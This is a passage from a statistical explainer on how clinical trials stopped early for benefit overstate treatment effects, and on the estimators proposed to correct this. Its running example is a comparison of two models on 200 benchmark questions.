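As a defence of early stopping, this is largely right. In the running example, the average over all runs is off by only 0.2 points, and a ratio of 0.71 between stopped and unstopped trials can't show that a data monitoring committee should have acted differently. But a doctor reading about a stopped trial still needs to know the conditional bias, which is 11 points in the example. Goodman and his co-authors went too far when they wrote that "estimates from trials stopped early for efficacy have negligible bias", because that is true only of the average over all trials with an early stopping rule, whether or not they stopped early.

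As the critics also pointed out, any comparison trials that had interim looks and didn't stop probably understate the effect, which exaggerates the gap. Only 55 of the 424 reported a planned stopping rule, though others may have had one without mentioning it. Even in an extreme case, the correction is modest. If every comparison trial had reported a 20% reduction when the truth was 25%, the average ratio would rise from 0.71 to about 0.76.

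Bassler and colleagues also compared the truncated trials with all trials of the same question, including the truncated ones, and found a ratio of 0.85. If the true relative risk were 0.80, a truncated trial would then report 0.68, a risk reduction of 32% instead of 20%. Goodman had earlier favoured this comparison because the average of all the trials is a better estimate of the truth than the average of those that happened not to stop. But it understates the gap when truncated trials make up much of the evidence, because it partly compares them with themselves. In their reply, the STOPIT investigators accepted that neither comparison is perfect. The ideal comparison would be with trials that had a fixed size and no provision for stopping, but such trials are rare and hard to identify from their reports. They argued that the best estimate could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.85, and that any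 value in that range represents a substantial exaggeration.

The simulation's result falls within that range. Its typical stopped trial reported a 55% reduction when the true reduction was about 40%, which gives a ratio of 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. This agreement somewhat supports the STOPIT figures, although it depends on the experts' guesses about how often new treatments work.

Korn, Freidlin and Mooney of the US National Cancer Institute, who were among the critics, looked at three cancer treatments in the STOPIT-2 sample. One stopped trial had found that 30% of patients with cancer of the oesophagus were alive three years after chemotherapy combined with radiotherapy, compared with none after radiotherapy alone. Its result was consistent with those of the unstopped trials. The stopped trials of trastuzumab, a breast-cancer drug, did look too favourable, but two of the three comparison trials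 had enrolled patients whose cancer had already spread. The third had patients like those in the stopped trials and found an even larger benefit. This is a fair criticism of the trastuzumab comparison, but across all the blood-disease and cancer trials in the sample, the STOPIT researchers found a ratio of 0.75, close to the overall figure.

The same three researchers had already reviewed the institute's cancer trials from 1990 to 2005 in *Stopping or Reporting Early for Positive Results in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Korn, Freidlin and Mooney, 2009). They found that results after more follow-up seldom differed much from the early ones. This is reassuring about whether the treatments work, but it is a weak test of exaggeration because the later results include the early data. If the team in the running example stopped with a 16-point lead and then asked the other hundred questions anyway,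 the combined lead would average 10.5 points, which would look fairly stable but still be twice the true lead.

*Stopping clinical trials early for benefit*, a simulation study by Freidlin and Korn, had reached a similar conclusion for treatments with a large true effect. The STOPIT investigators replied that it didn't cover treatments with little or no effect, for which a stopped trial is most misleading. Nobody knows beforehand how large a treatment's effect is. Montori and colleagues cite reports of two trials whose results crossed the stopping boundary, but which the monitors let continue because they found the results implausibly good. Neither trial showed a significant benefit in the end. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they are a more direct test than a comparison between different trials.

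Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming came closest to agreeing with STOPIT-2. They accepted that stopped trials tend to overstate the effect, but called the bias modest and noted that statisticians already have methods to correct it. They objected to using the bias as an argument against stopping, when continuing might mean giving patients a treatment known to be worse. The STOPIT group replied that the corrections won't help readers until researchers report them. The published report of the warfarin trial gave only the unadjusted relative risk, 0.11. An adjustment by Montori and colleagues raised it to 0.29 and widened the interval enough to include harm.

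### Stopped trials in a meta-analysis

In the thousand runs of the running example, leaving out the stopped runs made the pooled lead too low. Most statisticians on both sides agree that dropping stopped trials usually makes a meta-analysis worse too.

Senn, in *On the (ir)relevance of stopping rules in meta-analysis*, explains why with a simple example. The true effect is 1, each trial has one look at the halfway point, and the rule is lenient. Out of 100 trials, about 17 stop with an average estimate of 3.09 and 83 continue to the end with an average of 0.78. Counting every trial equally gives a combined estimate of 1.17, which is too high. But a completed trial has twice as much data as a stopped one, and a meta-analysis normally gives it about twice the weight:

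combined estimate = (17 × 3.09 + 2 × 83 × 0.78) / (17 + 2 × 83) ≈ 1

The exaggeration disappears because the first halves of the completed trials offset it. They average only 0.56, since any trial with a high enough first half would have stopped. Adding the 17 stopped trials gives the first halves of all 100 trials, which average 1. The second halves of the completed trials also average 1. Senn concludes that even someone who would adjust a stopped trial's result when considering it alone needn't adjust it before adding it to a meta-analysis.

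Leaving out the 17 stopped trials would reduce Senn's combined estimate to 0.78. Schou and Marschner (2013), in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping*, confirmed this downward bias in simulated meta-analyses. According to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (2020), Schou and Marschner put the underestimate in completed trials at about 10–20% of the true effect when the trial has adequate power and one interim look at the data halfway through, and higher when the look comes later.

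Schou and Marschner found a second problem that makes the first worse. A meta-analysis weights a completed trial by its full sample size, but such a trial contains less information about the treatment than its size suggests. A trial is completed only if the results from its first half fall below the stopping boundary, so those results do little to distinguish a good treatment from an excellent one. In an earlier conference abstract, *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring* (2011), they called the combination a "double whammy", because the completed trials with the most biased estimates also receive the most excess weight.

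Schou and Marschner concluded from these results that comparisons like the one in STOPIT-2 are not evidence of bias in truncated trials. Goodman made the same argument, which is correct only for the unconditional bias.

In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (Bassler, Montori and colleagues, 2013), the STOPIT group grants that a meta-analysis of trials with appropriate stopping rules will overestimate the effect only trivially on average. They remain concerned that stopped trials can have more influence than the theory assumes. This can happen when a stopped trial comes early and few others follow, when completed trials take longer to appear, or when disappointing trials are never published. They recommend repeating the meta-analysis without the stopped trials if these differ markedly from the rest and carry a lot of weight despite having few events.

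Such a repeat analysis is a *sensitivity analysis*, which tests whether a conclusion depends on a particular choice. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, recommends one for truncated trials too, according to Schou, Marschner and Askie, in *Treatment effect estimates for nontruncated trials need adjustment when conducting sensitivity analyses*. They point out that the repeat analysis has its own bias, because the trials left in are the ones that didn't have a lucky start. In their simulations, they combined 4, 12 or 24 trials, of which between a quarter and three-quarters had interim looks, and tried four approaches:

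- Simply dropping the truncated trials gave estimates that were too low.
- Keeping only trials with no interim looks was approximately unbiased but gave the most variable estimates of the three unbiased approaches, because it discards so much data.
- Adjusting the completed trials for the looks they had passed was also approximately unbiased, and less variable.
- Including all the trials without adjustment was approximately unbiased and the least variable of all.

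Dropping the truncated trials is expected to shrink the estimated effect somewhat, so a smaller effect alone doesn't show that they had distorted the original result. Many reports of completed trials don't describe their interim analyses, which a reviewer needs to know about to judge whether the decrease is larger than expected.

### When the correcting trials never come

Pooling works in Senn's example because all 100 trials take place, regardless of the others' results. In practice, a striking result can discourage further research, because ethics committees may refuse to let patients go without the new treatment and funders may consider the question settled. Prutsky, Domecq and colleagues (2013), in *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, call this a "freezing effect". If a field stops running trials once one of them looks impressive, it is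 in effect following a stopping rule, and its meta-analysis will be biased in the same way as a single stopped trial.

In the running example, suppose other teams learn about a run that stopped early with an average lead of 16 points. If nobody repeats the comparison, the pooled estimate stays at 16. One new run of 200 questions, with no interim look, lowers it to 8.7 points on average, and a second lowers it to 7.2. The estimate is still too high because it includes the lucky first run, and diluting that run takes a lot of new data.

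In *Randomized trials addressing a similar question are commonly published* (2017), Murad, Guyatt and colleagues took 207 truncated trials published between 1970 and 2007 and searched for later trials of similar questions up to August 2015. Of the truncated trials, 102 had at least one successor, and typically two. The other 105 had none. Some of those questions were probably settled, so 105 is an upper limit on how often freezing occurred.

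Murad and colleagues suspect that the researchers who ran the later trials doubted the decision to stop the earlier ones. They argue that if it had become unethical to withhold the treatment, then it was unethical in the later trials too. But researchers gave a reason for going ahead in only 99 of the 262 later trials. The most common reason, given in 41 of them, was to test the treatment in a different population or setting. Only 12 cited the small size of the truncated trial. Small truncated trials were also no more likely than large ones to be followed by another trial, so further research wasn't concentrated where the first estimate was least reliable.

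Even after a correcting trial, practice may be slow to change. Catalog of Bias describes a trial of activated protein C for severe sepsis, published in 2001, that was stopped early after interim results suggested the drug reduced deaths. A later trial didn't confirm the benefit and raised concerns about bleeding, but guidelines kept recommending the drug for several years, until it was withdrawn from the market in 2010–11. The follow-up trial that Catalog of Bias lists, published in 2005, enrolled patients at low risk of death, so doctors with sicker patients could have found reasons to discount it.

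## Corrections that are right on average over all possible runs

When no later trial corrects an exaggerated result, the only way to correct it is with the run's own data. Most statisticians who have worked on this look for an *estimator* (a rule for turning data into an estimate) whose error averages zero, or nearly zero, over every run the design could produce. The naive estimate already comes fairly close. In the running example, it averages 5.2 points when B's true lead is 5.

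The team can't just subtract the remaining 0.2, because that amount depends on the true lead, which is unknown. The three methods below avoid this problem in different ways.

### Whitehead's bias-adjusted estimate

Whitehead (1986), in *On the bias of maximum-likelihood-estimation following a sequential test*, described a way to estimate the bias and the effect together. It looks for the true lead x at which the naive estimate, averaged over all runs, would equal the lead the team observed:

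x + bias(x) = observed lead

With one look at the halfway point, the earlier formula for the unconditional bias turns this into

x + (s/2) × φ(c − x/s) = observed lead

No simple formula gives x, but repeated guessing finds it quickly. Suppose the run stopped with a lead of 16 points. If the true lead were also 16, the bias would be 0.92, and subtracting that from the observed 16 gives a next guess of 15.08. The bias at 15.08 is 0.97, so the guess after that is 15.03. Further guesses hardly change, and the adjusted estimate is 15.0 points. Robertson and colleagues describe a shortcut by Guo and Liu that stops after one step, which gives 15.1 here.

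The unconditional bias in this design is at most 1 point, so Whitehead's method cannot move any result by more than that. Early stops overstate B's lead by 11 points on average, and the method removes only about 1 of those points.

For a more complicated stopping rule, there may be no formula for the bias, but it can be estimated by simulation. The team picks a candidate value for the true lead, simulates the whole design several thousand times with that value, and adjusts it until the average of the simulated estimates equals the observed lead. Pinheiro and DeMets proposed a procedure of this kind, and Robertson and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to Whitehead's.

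One of the method's two weaknesses is that it has no reliable confidence interval. Whitehead gave an approximate standard error in 1986, but Whitehead, Desai and Jaki left the method out of their comparison in *Estimation of treatment effects following a sequential trial of multiple treatments* (2019) for lack of an accurate interval.

The corrected estimate also depends on questions the team never asked. Suppose a second team sees the same 16-point lead after 100 questions and stops at the same boundary, but had planned to ask 900 more questions instead of 100. The longer second stage would have diluted an unlucky start more, so the overall bias of this design is larger, and Whitehead's equation gives 14.2 points instead of 15.0 for the same data.

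### The minimum-variance unbiased estimate

The first hundred questions give an unbiased estimate if one uses it for every run. Each run includes those questions whatever happens later, so the first-look lead averages exactly 5 points over all runs. But this estimate discards half the data from the 96% of runs that go on to 200 questions. Its standard error is 5 points, compared with 3.5 for a full run of 200 questions with no interim look.

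The Rao–Blackwell theorem, a standard result in statistics, shows how to use the wasted data without introducing bias. The method replaces the first-look lead with its average over all the ways the final result could have been divided between the first hundred questions and the second hundred.

Take a run that finishes 200 questions with a lead of y points. Its first-half lead may have been higher than y and its second-half lead lower, or the reverse. If there had been no interim look, the possible first-half leads would follow a bell curve centred on y. Their standard deviation would be s/√2, or 3.5 points, because the first half differs from y by half the gap between two independent halves. But the run did not stop, so its first-half lead must have been below 14. Cutting the curve off at 14 and averaging what remains gives

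estimate = y − (s/√2) × φ(k) / Φ(k), where k = (cs − y) / (s/√2)

If the final lead is 10 points, k is 1.13 and about 13% of the curve lies above 14. Removing that part lowers the average by 0.9, so the estimate is 9.1 points.

If a run stopped at the first look, its data consist of only the first hundred questions, and only one first-look lead is consistent with them. There is nothing to average, so if the run stopped with a lead of 16 points, the corrected estimate is also 16 points.

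The correction therefore changes only the estimates from runs that continued. Out of a thousand runs, the 36 that stop early still average 16.0 points, and the other 964 average 4.6, which brings the overall average to exactly 5. The naive estimates from those 964 runs averaged 4.8, which was already slightly too low, and the method lowers them further to offset the overestimates from the runs that stopped early.

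This correction can produce odd results. A run that finishes all 200 questions with a 16-point lead gets an estimate of 11.8 points, while one that stopped after 100 questions with the same lead gets 16. No completed run can get an estimate above 14, because the estimate is an average of first-look leads that were all below 14.

The same thing happened with MUSEC, a cannabis trial that narrowly missed its stopping boundary and continued. The cannabis extract's observed advantage was 13.7 percentage points, and Robertson and colleagues calculate a minimum-variance unbiased estimate of 12.8. They report a reviewer's objection that a trial that continues past its interim look has probably underestimated the effect, so lowering the estimate further is arguably undesirable.

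Emerson and Fleming (1990), in *Parameter-estimation following group sequential hypothesis-testing*, helped develop estimation for normally distributed data of this kind. Liu and Hall (1999) showed that many unbiased estimators exist for such a design, and that the "minimum-variance" one has the smallest variance only among those that are *truncation-adaptable*, meaning that they ignore planned looks that never took place. Liu, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation following a group sequential test for distributions*, extended the result to a wider family of distributions, including the one for pass-or-fail outcomes.

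That condition also explains why the 16 points can't change. If an estimate doesn't depend on looks that never took place, it must be the same after a stop at 100 questions as it would be if the plan had been to ask only 100. Under that plan there is no selection, and the ordinary average is the only unbiased estimate. This constraint doesn't apply to Whitehead's method, which uses the plan for the second stage.

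With more than two looks, the averaging has to go back one look at a time. *Estimation of the relative risk following group sequential procedure* (2011) does this with a recursion in which the estimate at each look is a weighted average of the possible estimates at the look before. Robertson and colleagues warn that the computation can become heavy with about four or more looks.

Whitehead and colleagues avoid the algebra by simulating the trial backwards. They had in mind a trial of four sepsis treatments with roughly 20 possible looks, in which doctors would drop inferior treatments. Their program starts from the final number of patients and survivors on each treatment and randomly picks which of them were included in the earlier looks. It discards any sequence that would have ended the trial sooner or dropped a different treatment, and averages the first-look estimates from the rest.

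A team comparing two models could do much the same by repeatedly shuffling its 200 scored questions, treating the first 100 as the interim look, and discarding every shuffle in which the run would have stopped there.

### The median-unbiased estimate

A median-unbiased estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. To construct one, the team first has to rank every possible outcome of the run by how strongly it favours B. This is easy in a run of fixed length, where a larger lead is stronger evidence. With an interim look, it isn't obvious whether a lead of 15 points after 100 questions should rank above or below a lead of 13 points after 200.

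*Stage-wise ordering* ranks runs first by when they ended, then by the size of the lead. Any run stopped for a high result at the first look ranks above any completed run. A 14-point lead that stopped the run at the first look therefore ranks above a 20-point lead after the full 200 questions. Robertson and colleagues describe this ordering as the predominant choice.

Let P(x) be the probability of an outcome ranked at least as high as the observed one if the true lead were x. The median-unbiased estimate is the value of x for which P(x) is one half.

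For a run that stopped at 16 points, the only outcomes ranked as high are first-look leads of 16 or more, so

P(x) = 1 − Φ((16 − x)/s)

This equals one half when x is 16. The estimate is the same as the naive one, because only a more impressive early stop can rank above an early stop.

For a run that finished with a lead of y, every early stop counts as more extreme:

P(x) = 1 − Φ(c − x/s) + Pr(first-look lead below cs, and final lead at least y)

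Suppose a run finishes with a lead y of 10 points. If the true lead were 9.8, about 20% of runs would stop early and another 30% would finish with a lead of at least 10, for a total of about half. The estimate is therefore 9.8, slightly below the naive estimate of 10.

Emerson and Fleming proposed a different ordering, which ranks outcomes by the size of the estimate, regardless of when the run ended. Some completed runs would then rank above the 16-point stop, so the median-unbiased estimate for that stop would drop to 15.3. They found that their ordering compared favourably with two earlier ones across a variety of designs. But like Whitehead's method, it has the drawback that the estimate for a stopped run depends on a second stage that never happened.

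The ranking that produces a median-unbiased estimate also produces a matching p-value and confidence interval, and *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* favors the stage-wise version for this reason. Robertson and colleagues add that median-unbiased estimates work for some trials whose investigators changed the plan midway, where the other two methods cannot be used.

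### Comparing the estimates

The three methods treat the same results quite differently.

| Result of the run | Naive | Whitehead | Minimum-variance unbiased | Median-unbiased (stage-wise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after 100 with a lead of 16 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Finished 200 with a lead of 5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Finished 200 with a lead of 10 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Finished 200 with a lead of 16 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 11.8 | 13.5 |

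Variance matters as well as bias when choosing between these estimators. An estimator's *variance* measures how widely its estimates scatter around their own average, and an unbiased estimator with a large variance can be far off in any single run. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. A slightly biased estimator can therefore have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one if its variance is enough lower.

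Robertson and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2022 and reviewed 145 papers on estimation after trials that adapt to their own data. For trials that may stop early, they report that the minimum-variance unbiased estimate tends to have a larger mean squared error than the naive estimate. Whitehead's estimate usually has a smaller mean squared error than the unbiased one, especially in small samples. The median-unbiased estimate reduces the bias but can increase the mean squared error.

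In the running example, with a true lead of 5 points, the figures are as follows.

| | Naive | Whitehead | Minimum-variance unbiased | Median-unbiased (stage-wise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean among early stops | 16.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Mean among the rest | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Mean over all runs | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Mean squared error | 15.6 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 15.1 |

Here the unbiased estimate has less bias and a smaller mean squared error than the naive one, contrary to the general pattern in the review. Its mean squared error is still smaller if B's true lead is 10 points (18.0 against 19.5), but larger if the lead is 15 (22.5 against 18.3). The correction lowers high estimates from completed runs, which brings them closer to the truth when the true lead is modest. At a true lead of 15 points, the corrected estimates from completed runs are all too low, because none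 can exceed 14.

Robertson and colleagues found the same reversal when they simulated the MUSEC design. The unbiased estimate varied slightly less than the naive one when the true advantage was 10 percentage points, and slightly more when it was 18. A team can't choose the better estimator for its trial without some idea of the true effect, so Robertson and colleagues recommend comparing the candidates over a range of plausible effects before the trial starts and writing the choice into the analysis plan.

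These corrections may not always be worthwhile. Berckmoes and colleagues conclude that the ordinary average is safe to use in many realistic cases. The running example supports them on the measure they use, since the squared bias contributes only 0.04 to the naive estimate's mean squared error of 15.6 and the rest is variance. The corrections also take some effort to apply. Few of the papers in the review work through a real trial, and even fewer provide code, although standard statistical packages can calculate the median-unbiased estimate.

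### The results that get announced

These corrections hardly change the estimate from a run that stops early with a large lead, which is the kind of run people hear about. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* gives an invented example of a cancer trial that stopped at its first interim look, after about two-thirds of the planned events. The naive hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progressed or patients died in the two groups, was 0.61. The stage-wise median-unbiased estimate was also 0.61, and Whitehead's was 0.62.

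According to the paper, the estimates are so close that it makes no practical difference which one is reported, and their closeness confirms that unconditional bias is unlikely to be a problem in this trial. That is a fair reading, but a doctor might easily take it to mean that 0.61 is about right. The closeness doesn't show this, because the median-unbiased estimate would have matched the naive one after any stop at the first look, however exaggerated the result.

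In Robertson and colleagues' simulations with a true advantage of 10 percentage points for the cannabis extract, 15% of trials stopped at the interim look, and their estimates averaged 18.8 points. Each of the corrected estimates also averaged 18.8 points in those trials. For Whitehead's method, this was partly because the researchers applied his correction only to trials that continued. They reasoned that first-look results are unbiased over all trials, which is true, but the trials that stopped are a selection from those results. Applying Whitehead's equation to them as well would have lowered the average only slightly.

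These estimators make the errors cancel over all runs, as their designers intended. But suppose a laboratory announces a new model only when its evaluation stops early, and the new model is always 5 points better than the old one. Even if the laboratory always used the minimum-variance unbiased estimate, the leads it announced would average 16 points.

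## Corrections for runs already known to have stopped early

Anyone reading that laboratory's announcement knows that the run stopped early, but the estimators in the previous section don't use this information. They are right on average because overestimates in stopped runs cancel underestimates in completed runs, which this reader will never see. Troendle and Yu objected to this in 1999, asking whether such a balance leaves a scientist who knows when the trial stopped "any happier" (quoted in Robertson and colleagues). They proposed judging an estimate only against other trials that stopped at the same point, which statisticians call *conditioning* on the stop.

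In the running example, this means comparing a reported 16-point lead only with the leads in other runs that stopped after 100 questions, and leaving out the 96% of runs that went on to 200. Among the stopped runs, the naive estimate is 11 points too high on average, so a correction for those runs has to be large. Robertson and colleagues also quote Zhang and co-authors, who find unconditional bias most helpful when designing a trial but see value in assessing conditional bias once it has stopped, especially if it stopped at a very early look. Robertson and colleagues slightly prefer conditional estimators but report no consensus among statisticians.

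### The evidence in the decision to stop

The argument against conditioning on the early stop is that it discards evidence about the models. If B's true lead is 5 points, 3.6% of runs stop early, compared with 58% if it is 15 points, so an early stop is evidence for a large lead over a small one.

Marschner found a way to separate the two kinds of evidence, which Robertson and colleagues describe. It uses the *likelihood* of a candidate value for the true lead, which measures how probable the observed result would be if that candidate were correct. For a run that stopped early, the likelihood is a product of two parts:

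likelihood = (chance of stopping early) × (likelihood of this lead among runs that stop early)

The first part is the *design likelihood* and the second is the *conditional likelihood*. The naive estimate maximises their product, while a conditional estimate maximises only the conditional likelihood.

Suppose the run stopped with a lead of 16 points, and compare two candidates for the true lead, 16 and 5. The design likelihood favours 16 by 18 to 1, because 66% of runs would stop early if the true lead were 16 and far fewer would if it were 5. The conditional likelihood favours 5, but only by 1.6 to 1. Together they favour 16 by about 11 to 1. Most of the run's evidence about these two candidates therefore comes from the fact that it stopped early, and conditioning discards that evidence.

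This doesn't make the naive estimate right, because neither likelihood accounts for how common large leads are, which the next section covers.

### The conditional maximum likelihood estimate

To find the conditional estimate, write y for the observed lead, x for the candidate true lead and a for c − x/s, the luck needed to stop. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the conditional likelihood is

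−(y − x)² / (2s²) − log(1 − Φ(a))

The first term comes from the bell curve, and the second divides by the chance of stopping. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

x + s × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)) = y

The left-hand side is the earlier formula for the mean estimate among early stops. The *conditional maximum likelihood estimate* is therefore the value of the true lead for which that mean equals the lead the team observed.

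Troendle and Yu used Whitehead's method of solving for the bias and the effect together, but replaced the unconditional bias with the conditional bias. Robertson and colleagues credit Fan, DeMets and Lan with showing that this *conditional bias-adjusted estimate* is the same as the conditional maximum likelihood estimate. Unlike Whitehead's original estimate, it doesn't depend on how many more questions the team had planned to ask.

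The equation gives the following results in the running example.

| Lead when the run stopped | Conditional estimate | Chance of an early stop if that estimate were true |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.8 | 98% |
| 20 | 18.3 | 81% |
| 18 | 14.1 | 51% |
| 16 | 5.2 | 4% |
| 15 | −8.7 | 3 in a million |
| 14.25 | −80 | about 1 in 10⁷⁸ |

The correction hardly changes an observed 25-point lead for B, because nearly every run would stop early if the true lead were that large, so there is little selection to correct for. It reduces a 16-point lead as intended, and the result happens to be almost exactly the true lead of 5. But it turns a 15-point lead for B into a lead of nearly 9 points for A, and a 14.25-point lead for B into an 80-point lead for A.

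The conditional estimate also depends heavily on the stopping boundary. With the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the same 16-point lead would give an estimate of 14.4 instead of 5.2. A team that stopped without a written rule can't calculate the estimate.

### Why the estimate collapses near the boundary

When the true lead is well below the boundary, runs that stop early exceed the boundary by only a little on average. The average excess is 2.0 points if B's true lead is 5 points, 1.5 if the models are equal, and 1.0 if A leads by about 9. It keeps shrinking as B gets worse but never reaches zero. Solving the equation for an excess of a quarter of a point therefore gives an estimate that B is far worse than A.

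When the true lead is far below the boundary, the average excess is roughly s² divided by the distance between them. Turning this around gives an approximation for results close to the boundary:

conditional estimate ≈ cs − s² / (y − cs)

The exact boundary is 13.985 points, so a lead of 14.25 exceeds it by 0.265. Dividing 25 by 0.265 gives 94, and 94 points below the boundary is −80. Halving the excess doubles this distance. A model that was 80 points worse would essentially never reach the boundary, so the design likelihood would rule out such values, but conditioning has removed that likelihood from the calculation.

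Stopped runs often have leads close to the boundary. Any lead below about 15.5 points gives a negative corrected estimate, which puts the wrong model ahead. If B's true lead is 5 points, half of early stops give a negative estimate, and one in ten gives an estimate above 15. Even if B's true lead is 15 points, a fifth of early stops give a negative estimate.

Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs (2018), in *Conditional Bias Reduction Can Be Dangerous*, proved that the average size of the conditional estimate's error can be infinite. In their example, the treatment has no effect, and the trial stops halfway if the total so far is zero or higher. The conditional estimate's average error is then infinite however large the trial is, while the naive estimate's shrinks towards zero as the trial gets larger.

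Under the approximation above, runs that exceed the boundary by 0.01 to 0.1 points are roughly a tenth as common as runs that exceed it by 0.1 to 1 point, but their estimates are about ten times as far off, so both groups contribute about equally to the average error. Runs that exceed it by 0.001 to 0.01 points contribute about as much again, and so does each smaller range without end. All these errors are downward, so the conditional estimate, which was meant to remove an upward bias of 11 points, has an average of minus infinity among runs that stopped early.

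No real evaluation would produce an infinite error, because scores come in whole questions and no model can trail by more than 100 points. The result is best read as a warning about what happens near the boundary. The more serious problem for a team choosing between models is that half the corrected results can favour the wrong model.

No estimate based only on the lead in a stopped run is unbiased for every possible true lead. To cancel the conditional bias exactly, a correction would have to leave every lead above the boundary unchanged and subtract an infinite amount from a lead exactly on it. In a completed run, the average over the second hundred questions is unbiased, because those questions did not affect the decision to continue.

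### Penalised estimates

Several statisticians have looked for a compromise between the naive and conditional estimates. Robertson and colleagues mention two hybrids by Fan and co-authors, with smaller variance and mean squared error than the conditional estimate. Shimura and co-authors changed the bias calculation by combining the interim result with the effect the investigators had assumed when choosing the sample size.

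Marschner, Schou and Martin (2022), in *Estimation of the treatment effect following a clinical trial that stopped early*, began from the problem that a trial can stop because a treatment looks beneficial and then report an adjusted estimate that says otherwise. They placed the naive and conditional estimates at the two ends of a scale, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

x + λ × s × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)) = y

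Setting λ = 0 gives the naive estimate, and λ = 1 gives the conditional one. Intermediate values give a *penalised* estimate, which uses part of the design likelihood. The rule for choosing λ, set out in *Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs II* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2025), is that a result exactly on the boundary must give an estimate of zero. Any result above the boundary then gives a positive estimate.

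In the running example, putting x = 0 and y = cs into the equation gives

λ = c × (1 − Φ(c)) / φ(c) = 0.90

The estimate therefore keeps a tenth of the logarithm of the design likelihood, which is enough to prevent the collapse. A 20-point lead becomes 18.5 points, a 16-point lead 9.4, a 15-point lead 5.4 and a 14.25-point lead 1.5.

The average over all early stops is much closer to the truth than the naive one.

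| True lead | Naive mean among early stops | Penalised mean among early stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| 15 | 18.4 | 13.9 |

When the models are equal, the penalised estimate still makes B look better than it is, because the estimate can never be negative. Setting it to zero at the boundary is a convention that keeps it consistent with the decision to stop, but the data give no reason to estimate zero difference for a run that barely reached the boundary. Marschner and colleagues recommend using the penalised estimate to supplement the conventional analysis, not replace it.

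Its confidence intervals also perform better. Robertson and colleagues (2025) simulated the MUSEC cannabis trial with a true advantage of 13.7 percentage points. They compared three kinds of 95% interval in the 31% of simulated trials that stopped early.

| Interval | Contained the true value | Average width, in points | Excluded zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7% | 22.5 | 100% |
| Conditional likelihood | 99.5% | 146 | 3% |
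| Penalised | 99.3% | 29.8 | 100% |

The conditional interval nearly always contains the true difference because it is so wide. Even when cut off at the largest possible differences, plus and minus 100 points, it has an average width of 109 points. The penalised interval is about a third wider than the ordinary one, which is reasonable given that it allows for the early stop. However, when a trial stops almost exactly on the boundary, the penalised interval doesn't contain the penalised estimate, because the estimate is close to zero while the method forces the whole interval above zero.

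Real trials give the penalised estimate some support. *Estimating Treatment Effects After a Positive Initial Interim Analysis* (Soon, Marschner and colleagues, 2024) examined 71 cancer trials that had reported a positive result at their first interim look and then published a later analysis. The unadjusted interim hazard ratios tended to exaggerate the treatment effect compared with the later analyses, but the penalised ratios did not. For overall survival, the exaggeration was greater in trials with earlier looks, and the adjustment removed that pattern too.

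This test is weaker than it looks because the later analyses include the interim data, so they are probably still somewhat too favourable. A treatment's effect can also change for reasons unrelated to the stop. In ENZAMET, a prostate-cancer trial in the sample, the share of patients due to receive early chemotherapy rose from 23% in the first recruitment period to 60% in the second. All three developers of the penalised estimate also helped carry out the comparison, so an independent check would be useful.

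### Whether to report a conditional estimate

*Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, whose authors include statisticians from drug companies and European regulators, concludes that conditional estimators are "currently not seen as a good default choice" for reporting trial results. The paper argues that these estimators reduce the conditional bias without removing it, vary more than the naive estimate, and have improvised confidence intervals that may contain the true value less often than they should. When a trial has stopped for benefit, they can also estimate an effect in the opposite direction. The paper's last reason is Freidlin and Korn's argument that trials stopped early usually exaggerate the effect only slightly more than comparable positive trials of fixed size.

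The conditional estimate's variance and contradictory results are good reasons not to use it as the main estimate. The other arguments are weaker. A partial reduction in bias is still better than none, and the fact that other positive trials also overestimate effects doesn't make a stopped trial's estimate more accurate. The paper's preferred method, stage-wise median-unbiased estimation, makes no correction when a trial stops at the first look.

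In the paper's invented cancer trial, the naive hazard ratio was 0.61 (interval 0.44 to 0.84) and the conditional estimate was 0.78 (interval 0.45 to 0.98). The first implies that the drug cuts the rate of progression or death by 39%, and the second by 22%. Either could be closer to the truth, but the gap between them gives a doctor reason not to rely on the 39%. The paper is "hesitant" to put the conditional estimate on a drug's label, and calls for more debate between regulators, companies and academics.

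Large gaps of this kind also occur in real trials. CancerNetwork's *Systemic Review Finds Large Differences Between Hazard Ratios of Small Events* describes a review of cancer trials in which adjusted and unadjusted hazard ratios differed most when the interim look included few events or the result was close to the boundary. The reviewers suggested showing both figures to the committee that decides whether to stop. That seems sensible, since the committee could then see how uncertain the size of the effect is when a result is just past the boundary.

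### Every estimate from one trial

MUSEC allows a comparison of all these methods on real data. Because the trial continued past its interim look, the conditional correction goes upwards here, to make up for a first stage that was probably unlucky. For a completed run, the equation becomes

x − (s/2) × φ(a) / Φ(a) = y

when the look comes exactly halfway. In the model comparison, a run that finished 200 questions with a 16-point lead would have a conditional estimate of 20.4, compared with 5.2 for a run that stopped at 100 with the same lead.

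Robertson and colleagues calculated the following estimates of the cannabis extract's advantage, in percentage points. They ignored a change the investigators made to the planned sample size at the interim look, because fewer of the methods can account for it. The standard errors assume a true advantage of 14 points.

| Estimate | Advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| **Correct or nearly so over all trials** | | |
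| First stage only | 14.4 | 5.7 |
| Median-unbiased (stage-wise) | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| Whitehead | 13.3 | 5.5 |
| Minimum-variance unbiased | 12.8 | 5.4 |
| **Correct or nearly so over trials that continue** | | |
| Second stage only | 11.4 | 11.1 |
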